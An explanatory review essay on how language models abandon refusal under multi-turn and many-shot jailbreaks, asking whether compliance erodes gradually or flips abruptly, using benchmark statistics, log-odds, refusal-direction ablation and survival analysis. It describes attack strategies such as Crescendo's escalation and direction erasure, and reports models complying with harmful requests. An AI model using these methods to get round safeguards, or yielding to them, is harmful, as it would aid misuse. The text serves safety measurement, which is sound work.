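# Gradual Erosion and Abrupt Flips in How Language Models Abandon Refusal

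## What would count as gradual, and what as abrupt?

Refusal means that a language model declines a harmful request, and compliance means that it carries the request out. Developers train chat models to refuse after the models have learned to predict text, and this mostly works against blunt requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets compliance anyway. Many jailbreaks are short and rely on wording or disguise, but two kinds rely on the amount of text. A many-shot jailbreak is a single long prompt with many examples of the unwanted behaviour, sometimes hundreds, which the model then continues. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker leads the model over several turns (a turn is one user message with the model's reply) to something it would refuse if asked outright.

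In both cases, the same model refuses when it has little text in its context and complies when it has more. The change is gradual erosion if each turn makes compliance slightly more likely, and an abrupt flip if the likelihood barely moves until some point and then rises sharply. The difference matters for stopping an attack in progress, because erosion would give warning signs and a flip might not. The two are hard to tell apart, partly because researchers use "abrupt" for several different findings.

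Recent commercial models do fail in long conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks on the whole group in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
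|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models, including Nova Micro in the table, moved the other way, so more turns do not always help the attacker. The two columns also use different attacks (prompt templates in one, conversational strategies in the other), so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of extra turns.

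Cisco has a commercial interest in alarming numbers because it sells security products for AI systems, including the AI Defense line promoted on its blog (Chang and Varakantam, 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*). Its testers picked deliberately hard prompts and ran the models without the filters that a finished product might add. Still, FAR.AI, a research organisation that is not a vendor, also found very large differences between developers when it tested newer models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in July 2026, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

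Totals like these do not show how a conversation fails. Conley and Chang record each attack as a success or a failure, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. GPT-5.4's 24.68% would be the same whether a quarter of the attacks always worked and the rest never did, or every attack had a one-in-four chance. A multi-turn test can also record failures that earlier turns did not cause. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 models and recorded four jailbreaks, three of them in the first round, when there were no earlier turns. Four jailbreaks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that failing a multi-turn test does not always mean a model was worn down over many turns.

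### Compliance as a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, give the usual rule for the probability q of token i:

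q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. When T is close to zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and when T is very high, it picks among all tokens evenly. At ordinary settings, the model can refuse a request on one run and answer the same request on the next.

The scores depend on the prefix, which is all the text the model has read when it begins a reply: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. The compliance probability, p, is the share of replies that comply when the model answers the same prefix many times. Ignoring partial answers, the refusal probability is 1 − p. A single conversation contains only one reply per turn, so p can't be estimated without sampling the same turn again.

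Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled replies to single requests in this way. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests twenty times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every reply as refusal, partial answer or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, partial answers made up 10.9% of replies and full compliance 5.9%, so a study that counts partial answers as failures will report a far higher p than one that does not. Twenty runs can also easily miss rare compliance. If the true p is 1%, they will show no compliance about 82% of the time.

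Reasoning models complicate the definition because they write a chain of thought before the visible answer, and that chain is part of the prefix by the time the answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts on four open models, and then five answers from each chain. Fixing the chain removed much of the variation in whether the model complied. For GPT-OSS-20B almost none remained, with an average standard deviation of 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. A reasoning model can thus have a p of 50% given the conversation alone, and a p near 0 or near 1 given the conversation plus the chain it has just written. A claim about how sharply p moves is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the prefix includes the chain.

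Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for following p through a conversation, because percentages compress changes near 0% and 100%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the ratio of the chance of compliance to the chance of anything else.

| Log-odds | Odds of compliance | p |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 to 148 | about 0.7% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
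| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

The log-odds scale is appealing because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so equal amounts of evidence produce equal steps. But equal steps in log-odds can change p by very different amounts. A small step changes p nearly 38 times as much at 50% as at 0.7%.

Suppose each turn adds one unit, starting from −5. After three turns the compliance probability p has risen from 0.7% to 12%, and most observers would still say the model refuses. Four turns later p is 88%. This is gradual erosion, because p rises within a single conversation by small steps over many turns, and resampling the middle turns would give a mixture of refusals and answers. Now suppose one turn adds all ten units. This is an abrupt flip, because p goes from near 0 to near 1 within about one turn,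 and resampling would give almost pure refusal before that turn and almost pure compliance after it. The two cases follow the same formula and differ only in the size of the step per turn, which has to be measured.

### Four claims behind the word "abrupt"

The weakest claim is that one sampled reply differs from the last. Larsen found this in 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, and called it a decision flip, even if the change was only from refusal to partial answer. On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, five runs of the same text received differing labels for 23.6% of requests. At temperature 0, where the runs should be identical, the figure was still 5.1%, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and noise in the judge.

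No context had accumulated in any of these cases, but the same thing can happen in a conversation. If a model's p is 12% at every turn and the draws are independent, about 72% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one compliance. In the transcript, it will look like a sudden collapse after a run of refusals. Yet p has not risen, nothing inside the model has jumped, and the next reply will probably be a refusal. The reply has changed without any of the other changes that "abrupt" might refer to.

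A stronger claim is that p itself rises steeply as context accumulates. Testing this requires repeated sampling, or a task where one can read the probability directly from the model's scores. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) used the second method, with yes-or-no personality questions put to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the number of examples grew, the probability of the unwanted persona's answer rose slowly, then fast, then levelled off. How steep such a curve is depends on the unit on the horizontal axis. A rise spread over thirty examples is gradual per example, but an attacker who pastes all thirty into one message produces the whole rise in a single turn. The paper also fitted its formula to averages of the model's behaviour, and notes that the formula suits averages better than the raw data,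 so the curve does not establish what would happen with any one prompt.

This literature usually uses "phase transition" to mean a steep curve. The term is stricter in physics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the textbook idea, in which the parts of a system obey smooth laws but the whole behaves in a singular way. Some quantity either jumps, as the density of water does at boiling, or starts to grow from zero at a sharply defined point while fluctuations diverge. Strictly, such a singularity exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Arnold and colleagues explicitly use a looser definition, a sudden shift in qualitative behaviour as some control parameter varies. In one of their examples, a prompt asks whether a number is larger than 42, and the output of Mistral-7B-Instruct changes sharply as the number passes 42.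 A model that answers correctly should change its output at that point, and the change has little in common with a physical phase transition.

Bigelow and colleagues likewise write of "phases" and a "phase boundary", but their curve is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that converts log-odds to probabilities, and it is smooth at every point. Phase transitions in the strict sense may exist in other kinds of language models. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) found one numerically in a toy system built from random grammars, after an earlier claim of this kind had led to a dispute. That system is very different from a chatbot dropping a refusal. When a paper on jailbreaks reports a phase transition, it is safest to take this to mean that the curve is steep, and then to check how steep it is and against which variable the steepness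 is measured.

"Abrupt" can also describe a change in the model's internal state. This is a separate claim, because internal state and behavior need not change together. If some internal signal tracks the log-odds, it can drift at a constant rate while p rises steeply in the middle of its range. The signal can also jump with little visible effect, because a change from −12 to −6 still leaves p below 0.3%. Detecting either pattern requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads, and some idea of where in those numbers refusal shows up.

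The usual gauge of refusal inside a model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They ran 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". When they erased the component of the activations along this direction, the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests that they had almost always refused. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct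 directions for 11 categories of refusal, though strengthening any of them had much the same effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models. A measurement along a single direction is therefore a reasonable gauge of refusal in an ordinary chat model, and a rougher one in a model that reasons first.

The strongest claim is that the system has two stable states, refusing and complying, and that reversing the pressure that caused a switch between them is not enough to undo it. This is called hysteresis. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports an effect of this kind for sycophancy, where models kept leaning towards a user's wrong answer after a reset. A steep curve does not imply hysteresis, since p may fall back along the same curve once the pressure is gone. Because a model's only memory within a conversation is its prefix, whatever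 keeps it complying must be in that text, quite possibly in its own earlier answers.

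## What do averages over many conversations show, and what do they hide?

Few studies estimate p for a single conversation. Researchers usually run many conversations, label every reply, and report the share of safe replies at each turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports these averages for conversations far longer than the three to ten turns of a typical benchmark.

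Salmani and Lewis tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Every conversation opened with one of two harmful prompts, either a request for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or a request for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing for the same thing. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. They count depth in messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

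In the short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step. This produces a branching tree with 2,048 complete paths by depth 11, and the pair grew ten such trees for each model and prompt. A tree doubles in size with every message, so for the long conversations they dropped the branching and sampled 2,500 single paths per model and prompt. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

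| Model and prompt | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share starts to fall around depth 3 or 4, and the decline later slows a great deal. The share drops by an average of 8 to 11 percentage points per reply between the first and sixth replies, but by only about 0.4 to 0.5 points per reply between the sixth and the fifty-first.

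Gradual erosion in equal log-odds steps does not easily explain this slowdown, because p would then climb fastest near 50%, roughly where these curves flatten. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical prompt, the log-odds of an unsafe reply rise from −2.2 to 0.16 over the first five steps. At that pace, more than 99% of replies would be unsafe after ten more replies, but the actual figure is 72% after 45 more. Either the steps shrink as a conversation goes on, or some conversations turn unsafe early while others stay safe for a long time, and the average is compatible with both.

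Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages, which grew milder as the conversation went on. After depth 30 to 40, around half or more of these messages counted as safe for much of the remaining conversation. A smaller share of the model's replies counted as safe, and that share fell further near the end. If the model responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies. The continued fall suggests that the accumulated text matters, perhaps because the model's earlier concessions stay in the prefix and make further concessions more likely.

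They caution that a message Llama Guard labels safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. The number of turns, the user's accumulated text and the model's own earlier answers all grow together, so the experiment cannot show which of them causes the decline. The classifier may also label replies differently as the surrounding conversation becomes more adversarial. Two prompts are enough to show that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is.

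In *ADVERSA*'s preliminary 30-turn runs, the attacking model began to lose its objective after about 15 turns, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the other model for its insights. If Salmani and Lewis's simulated users drifted in the same way, some of their milder messages were no longer attacks, and it is less clear what the "unsafe" replies to those messages contained.

Their conversations also continue after the first unsafe reply, so the 28% in the table is the share of replies at depth 101 that were safe. The share of conversations with no unsafe reply up to that point could be much lower. Finding out when conversations first fail requires separate data.

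### A claimed threshold after the fourth turn

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, report a very different pattern, in which safety scores "remain stable for 3-4 turns, then decline sharply". They tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in Chinese and English, built around seven families of attack. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for safety. They call this pattern a phase transition, and suggest that each harmless-looking turn shifts the context a little until it crosses a critical threshold.

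The curves behind this claim cover only one of the seven attack families, the one in which the attacker builds a fallacious argument. Elsewhere in the paper, Cao and colleagues say the same curves fluctuate during the first three turns and degrade after turn 4, which is a weaker claim than stability followed by a sudden drop.

The bigger problem is that the requests change during the conversation. The people who wrote the dialogues typically started with broad, conceptual questions and moved on to specific ones. In one example involving the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the early turns discuss how to prevent child abuse and support families, and the unsafe question comes last. A model that judged each message on its own, with no memory of earlier turns, would score well on the early turns and badly on the late ones, and its average would drop at about the point where the questions turned harmful.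 The drop after turn 4 could therefore come from accumulated context, harsher questions or both, and the published curves don't show which.

This confound is common because many multi-turn attacks work by escalation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, used scripts that increase the pressure on the model over the conversation. In pilot runs, an extreme request at the start tended to get a simple refusal, while slowly escalating conversations led to more breaches, typically in later turns. Because severity rises with conversation length in these scripts, we can't tell from the late breaches whether context wears refusal down.

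Two other features of *SafeDialBench* limit what its curves can show. First, each tested model reads a history in which another model (GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM) gave the earlier answers, so the benchmark can't capture the mechanism Salmani and Lewis suspect, in which a model's own concessions affect its later replies. Second, the writers could end a dialogue once the attack had clearly worked or met a firm refusal, so the average at turn 8 covers a different selection of dialogues from the average at turn 3.

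### Two ways to reach 50%

Even in a study that avoided all of these problems, a smooth rise in unsafe replies would not be enough to establish gradual erosion, because two very different sets of conversations could produce the same curve.

Pictures A and B each contain 100 conversations. In A, p rises by 0.1 per turn in every conversation, from 0.1 at turn 1 to 1 at turn 10. In B, each conversation has a p of 0 until it switches to 1 and stays there, and ten conversations switch at each turn. The average is the same in both pictures at every turn, rising from 10% at turn 1 to 50% at turn 5 and 100% at turn 10, even though every conversation in A erodes gradually and every conversation in B flips abruptly. Running 10,000 conversations instead of 100 would only shrink the error bars around the same line.

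Sampling several replies to the same prefix can distinguish A from B. Suppose the model answers each conversation's text, up to and including the user's fifth message, twenty times. In A, each prefix gives about 10 compliant replies, usually between 6 and 14. In B, half the prefixes give 0 and half give 20. Chance is very unlikely to make A look like B, because if p were 0.5 for every prefix, the probability that even one of the 100 prefixes gave 0 or 20 would be about 1 in 5,000.

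The same contrast has a compact mathematical form. Score a compliant reply as 1 and any other reply as 0. The variance of these scores across all replies at a given turn then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part is variation within prefixes, meaning how much replies to the same text differ. The second is variation between prefixes, meaning how much the compliance probability differs from one conversation to another.

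| At turn 5 | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance probability | 0.5 in all 100 conversations | 0 in 50 conversations, 1 in the other 50 |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Compliant replies out of 20 | About 10 for every prefix | 0 or 20 |
| Variance within prefixes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance between prefixes | 0 | 0.25 |

The total variance is 0.25 in both cases because any yes-or-no outcome with an average of 0.5 has that variance. A study with one reply per conversation can therefore measure the total but not how it splits into variance within and between prefixes. Real models may well fall somewhere between these two cases, but where they fall has to be measured. If half the prefixes had a p of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the variance would be 0.16 within prefixes and 0.09 between them.

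Salmani and Lewis's trees already contain data of this kind. At depth 10, each tree has 1,024 different prefixes, and the model answers each one twice. In picture A, the two answers would get the same label half the time when p is 0.5, and in picture B they would always match. Two answers give little information about any one prefix, but the 1,024 pairs in each tree could give a usable estimate of the split if the analysis accounts for branches sharing their early messages. The published results give only the average rate at each depth.

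A large variance in compliance rates between prefixes at one turn does not prove that models flip abruptly. Some requests are easier to refuse, and a conversation's compliance rate might have taken four turns to climb from 0 to 1. Showing a flip requires resampling the same conversation at neighbouring turns and finding, say, that the model complies in 0 of 20 samples at turn 4 and 20 of 20 at turn 5.

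Psychologists have long known that a gradual average can hide abrupt changes in individuals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes this problem in experiments where people learn to sort objects by a rule. A person may discover the rule all at once, but different people discover it at different times, so the group's average climbs slowly. The psychologist Estes warned early on that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. *Slow or sudden* describes the same problem in animal experiments, where averaging hides how quickly many individuals go from novice to expert. In research on how people learn repeated lists, almost every experiment finds a gradual group curve, but *Revisiting Hebb* points out that this does not guarantee that individuals learn gradually.

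With only one reply per turn, lining conversations up at their first compliant reply instead of at turn 1 makes the problem worse. Every reply before the first compliance is a non-compliance by definition, so even picture A would show a flat line at 0 followed by a vertical jump. The method needs estimates of p before and after the event, which again means sampling each prefix many times.

Stopping conversations when they fail distorts the average in a different way. At turn 5 of picture B, 40 conversations have already switched. If the researchers had stopped those, 60 would remain, and ten of the 60 would now comply, so the average would be 17% instead of 50%. *ADVERSA* uses this design. Its scores did not rise gradually, and in the conversations that never produced a jailbreak they settled towards refusal by rounds 6 to 10. *ADVERSA* interprets this as a sign that the models did not erode.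 That may be right, but every conversation that failed had left the sample by round 2, and the 11 that remained were the least likely to show a steady decline.

### When the scoring creates the jump

Averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual, but the scoring method can also hide a gradual change. Suppose a judge scores replies from 1 for a firm refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the nine replies in a conversation score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A study that counts only a 5 as failure will record eight safe turns followed by a sudden failure.

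*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 models on contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and counted a reply as unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 5. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it leaves out the partial answers that would reveal erosion.

*ADVERSA* sets the cut-off at 4, which would move the collapse in the example from turn 9 to turn 7. Changing the cut-off is an easy way to check any reported jump. A real jump from 1 to 5 in a single turn stays at the same turn under either cut-off, so a jump that moves is probably an artifact of the scoring rule.

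*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this effect for benchmarks that test models of different sizes. Let Z_s be a continuous score for a model of scale s, and let τ be the threshold for success. The benchmark then reports

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

and A_s can change sharply even if Z_s changes smoothly. The same formula applies to a conversation if s stands for the turn instead. How sharp the change looks depends on the noise in the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve around their mean, the share above the threshold climbs from 2.5% to 97.5% while the mean moves by about four standard deviations. Suppose the mean rises by half a point per turn. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the climb takes about two turns and looks like a flip. With a standard deviation of 1, it takes about eight turns and looks like erosion. The underlying drift is the same in both cases.

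*SafeDialBench* is susceptible to this effect when it reports attack success rates, because it counts any score below 7 as a successful attack. The average scores in its main results all lie between 6.64 and 8.33, so a small shift in scores could move many replies past that threshold. It also scores each dialogue by its worst turn, so longer dialogues would fail more often even if the risk at each turn stayed constant.

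Some jumps may be real rather than artefacts. Researchers have had a similar argument over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but others remain under continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives an example from small models that differed only in random seed. Their results fell into separate clusters under both a strict pass-or-fail metric and a continuous one. These findings concern training, not conversations, so they bear on refusal only by analogy.

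A mean graded score of 3 could come from replies that all give partial help, or from a mixture of firm refusals and full answers. Other summary statistics may also hide how a model's replies changed. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) simulated five-turn conversations between children and 13 models, and scored each reply from 1 to 5. It reported the slope of a straight line through the scores, to capture gradual decline, and the largest drop below the first score, to capture the worst case. A conversation that falls from 5 to 4 in quarter-point steps declines by 0.25 points per turn on this measure, while one that scores 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 declines by 0.3. The largest drop is 1 point in both, so neither statistic would reliably distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop. The largest change between neighbouring turns would do better, although a single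 odd reply can inflate it.

What the score measures also matters. Arif and colleagues found that quality declined mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support, not because they generally produced more harmful content. On a chart labelled "child safety", that decline would look like the erosion of refusal, even though the models were refusing more.

### Asking the same question at every depth

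The confound in *SafeDialBench* is easy to remove by holding the question fixed and varying only the text before it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, did this with seven models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They generated harmless dialogues of more than 100 rounds, most of them with the model playing a fictional character. They then took ten evenly spaced prefixes, from an empty history to the full dialogue, and asked the same safe and unsafe questions after each one.

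At the start, models playing a character answered more of the unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogues grew longer, they refused more of these questions and behaved more like the plain models, apparently because the character's influence faded. In dialogues that centred on the character, they also refused more of the safe questions. A long context therefore does not erode refusal by itself, at least when the conversation is innocent, so erosion in an adversarial conversation must be caused by something else in that conversation.

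The experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues cannot show how sharply refusal changes. They set the temperature to 0 and took one reply per question, so they had no direct estimate of p. Their prefixes were about 11 rounds apart, too far to show whether a change happened within one turn. The published curves also average over models and characters.

Other studies hold the request fixed and vary the history. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sends the same small request, word for word, in four conditions: with no history, after a larger version of the request, after a harmless warm-up, and after an unrelated request that the model should refuse. The last three conditions each include one earlier exchange, so the number of turns cannot explain differences between them. The main experiment repeats each of 60 requests ten times per condition and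 model. Ten repeats seem enough for a rough estimate of p when there is no history, because they all share the same prefix. In the other conditions, the model writes a new earlier reply on each run, so the repeats mix variation within prefixes with variation between them.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) isolates the effect of length even more strictly by placing the same multi-step tasks in up to 200,000 tokens of padding. But a very long context also makes a model worse at the tasks. In preliminary runs, performance dropped markedly starting at around 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero. A model that can no longer complete a harmful task gets a low score whether or not it would have refused, so refusals need a separate count.

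An experiment that combines these pieces could settle the question. Researchers would record real adversarial conversations in which the model writes its own replies, cut each one at every turn, add the same harmful request after each cut, and sample about twenty replies each time. The request might seem out of place after some of the earlier cuts, so they would also need to test it after harmless conversations of the same length. With 100 adversarial conversations of ten turns, the experiment would take about 20,000 replies, not counting those for the harmless conversations. Salmani and Lewis generated more than six times as many for each model and prompt in their long conversations.

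## Does the risk of a first failure grow with each turn?

The share of unsafe replies at a given turn combines conversations that failed earlier with ones that are failing for the first time. Survival analysis instead records the turn at which each conversation first fails. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live after a treatment.

Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that the first failure comes at this turn, given that none has come before. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard at turn t and the share of conversations that survive beyond turn t are

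h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

To estimate h(t), researchers divide the number of first failures at turn t by the number of conversations that reached turn t without failing. Many conversations have not failed when the experiment stops after, say, ten turns. Statisticians call these censored, because any failure would have come later, at an unknown turn. Dropping them makes the model look weaker than it is, and treating them as permanently safe makes it look stronger. The standard Kaplan–Meier method includes each one in the denominator through its last turn.

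A third possible explanation, besides erosion and flips, is that every turn is a fresh attempt with the same chance of getting past the refusal. The earlier example with a constant p of 12% was of this kind. With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 65% of conversations fail within ten turns. Someone who compared that figure with the 10% for a single turn might well conclude, mistakenly, that the model had worn down.

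*AutoAdv* (2025) suggests that long interactions erode a model's defences. Its automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time with five. But five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the two success rates are not evidence for erosion. They don't rule it out either. If some requests are harder than others, repeated attempts would succeed less than 88% of the time, and something else, such as erosion, may have made up the difference.

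Erosion predicts a rising hazard, fresh attempts predict a flat one, and flips predict a spike, but only if most conversations flip at about the same turn. If each conversation has a 10% chance of flipping at every turn, the hazard is flat at 10%, as it is with fresh attempts. First-failure times can't distinguish these two cases, but the replies after the first failure could. A model that complied by chance will probably refuse next time, while a model that has flipped will probably comply again. Most automated attacks stop at the first success, so they never collect those replies.

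### Easy cases leave first

Suppose half the conversations have a constant hazard of 30% and the other half a constant hazard of 2%. The pooled hazard, which is what a researcher sees without knowing which conversation belongs to which half, falls steadily:

| Turn | Easy cases among the survivors | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 34% | 11% |
| 5 | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 3% |

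By turn 5, only 24% of the easy cases are left, compared with 92% of the hard ones. The pooled hazard falls because the survivors are mostly hard cases, not because any model has become more careful. The same effect can hide erosion: if every conversation's own hazard grew by a tenth of its value each turn, the pooled hazard would still drop from 16% to about 10% by turn 5.

Pooling conversations that each have a constant hazard can make the overall hazard fall, but never rise. A falling pooled hazard therefore shows very little, while a rising one shows that something changes during the conversation, possibly just the attacker's questions.

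The hazard fell steeply in *PsychJail* (2026). Its attacker had succeeded against Gemma-2-9B on 64% of prompts after one turn, 80% after two and 81% after three, so the hazards were about 64%, 44% and 6%. This is presumably partly because some prompts were harder than others, but the attacker's training also rewarded early success, so it probably learned to open with its best attempt.

Repeated sampling of a single prompt gives a cleaner view of unequal difficulty, because there is no conversation in which anything could build up. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked small open models with up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each harmful prompt, every copy sent on its own. Biroli explains the results with a trap model, borrowed from the physics of particles that escape from a trap by chance. For prompt b and alteration a, the chance of an unsafe answer is

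p = exp(−α_b − η_ba / T)

up to a maximum of 1. Here α_b is a barrier that belongs to the prompt, η_ba is a further barrier that depends on the alteration, and T is the temperature. Averaging p over alterations gives each prompt a constant chance per attempt, exp(−E_b), where E_b is the prompt's effective barrier. The share of prompts that survive N attempts is then roughly the average of exp(−N × exp(−E_b)) over all prompts.

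For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the barriers E_b have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A prompt with the mean barrier succeeds on about 1.2% of attempts, compared with about 7% for a prompt one standard deviation easier and about 0.2% for one a standard deviation harder.

Biroli's results imply that the hazard per attempt falls, from 5% at the second attempt to around 1% after a few hundred. Earlier work had described the pooled survival curve as a power law, N^−ν, where N is the number of attempts and the exponent ν is fixed. Biroli found that ν drifts upwards, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. The curve therefore gets steeper on the logarithmic axes that researchers use for these plots. But the hazard per attempt is about ν / N, which falls because N grows faster than ν.

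Eventually the hardest prompt in the dataset accounts for most of the remaining cases without a failure, and the pooled hazard settles at that prompt's constant rate. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this happened after about 100 attempts per prompt. Other researchers had reported a switch to a different law at large N, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of prompts (400 in these tests). A kink in a pooled curve can therefore come from the choice of test set rather than a change in the model's behavior.

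The trap model fits well, but its absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. In a blind human audit of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's replies, 14% of those the main judge flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter judge flagged. The drift in the exponent appeared with both judges.

### When failures actually happen

*ADVERSA* tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations. Three were jailbroken in round 1 (20%), one of the remaining 12 in round 2 (8%), and none of the other 11 in rounds 3 to 10. These results show no sign of gradual erosion.

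A constant risk of failure per round, equal across all 15 conversations, doesn't fit well either. Four failures in 115 rounds is about 3.5% per round, and at that rate all four would fall in the first two rounds only about once in 360 experiments. Differences in difficulty between tasks are a more likely explanation. Two of the three failures in round 1 involved the same task, writing a fake academic abstract, on two different models.

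These results come from one conversation for each combination of task and model. With three failures in 15, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard in round 1 runs from about 4% to 48%. Even if the true chance of a surviving conversation failing between rounds 3 and 10 were 24%, a sample of 11 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. The attacking model was also trained only on single messages, so it may have been bad at long conversations. Harry Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations for the study but could not afford them.

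The one failure in round 2 looks abrupt. GPT-5.2 refused outright, then gave a detailed answer after the attacker presented the request differently. One reply isn't enough to tell whether the accumulated text mattered, the new version was easier to grant even without any history, or the model complied by chance.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) also found more resistance late in a conversation. Across 100 harmful requests, the median severity of the replies peaked at a depth of 6 and then fell. But severity differs from the risk of a first failure, because a model could well become less harmful on average while some conversations were still failing for the first time.

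*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has far more data. It tested six models from four developers with 200 harmful goals, allowing up to ten turns per run. With Crescendo, a method that starts with harmless questions and escalates, the average turn of first full compliance ranged from 5.8 to 7.0 across models. With Violent Durian, a method that applies pressure from the first message, it ranged from 3.8 to 4.8 across the five models where the method ever worked.

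Wang and colleagues warn that these averages cover only successful runs and do not measure how fast a model gives way. Crescendo obtained full compliance from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 13% of runs, so its average of 5.8 turns leaves out the other 87%. In another experiment, they varied the format of Crescendo's messages between text, images and other media, and the successful runs became shorter on all six models, by 1.3 turns for Claude. But when they included the unsuccessful runs as censored at turn ten, they found no evidence that the attack had become faster.

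The averages still show that Crescendo's hazard rose, because they are all above 5.5, the midpoint of ten turns. With a constant hazard, each turn produces fewer first failures than the one before, because fewer conversations are left to fail, so the average turn of failure within ten turns must be below 5.5. The same is true of any mixture of constant hazards. Erosion would make the hazard rise, but so would starting with harmless questions, which give the model nothing harmful to comply with.

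Violent Durian is a better test because it does not begin with harmless questions, and its averages are all below 5.5. About 39% of its successes came in the first three turns, compared with the 38% expected if each of the six models had a constant hazard matched to its overall success rate. Treating each turn as a fresh attempt therefore fits the timing closely, although a hazard that rose within each conversation could give a similar figure if the goals also differed enough in difficulty.

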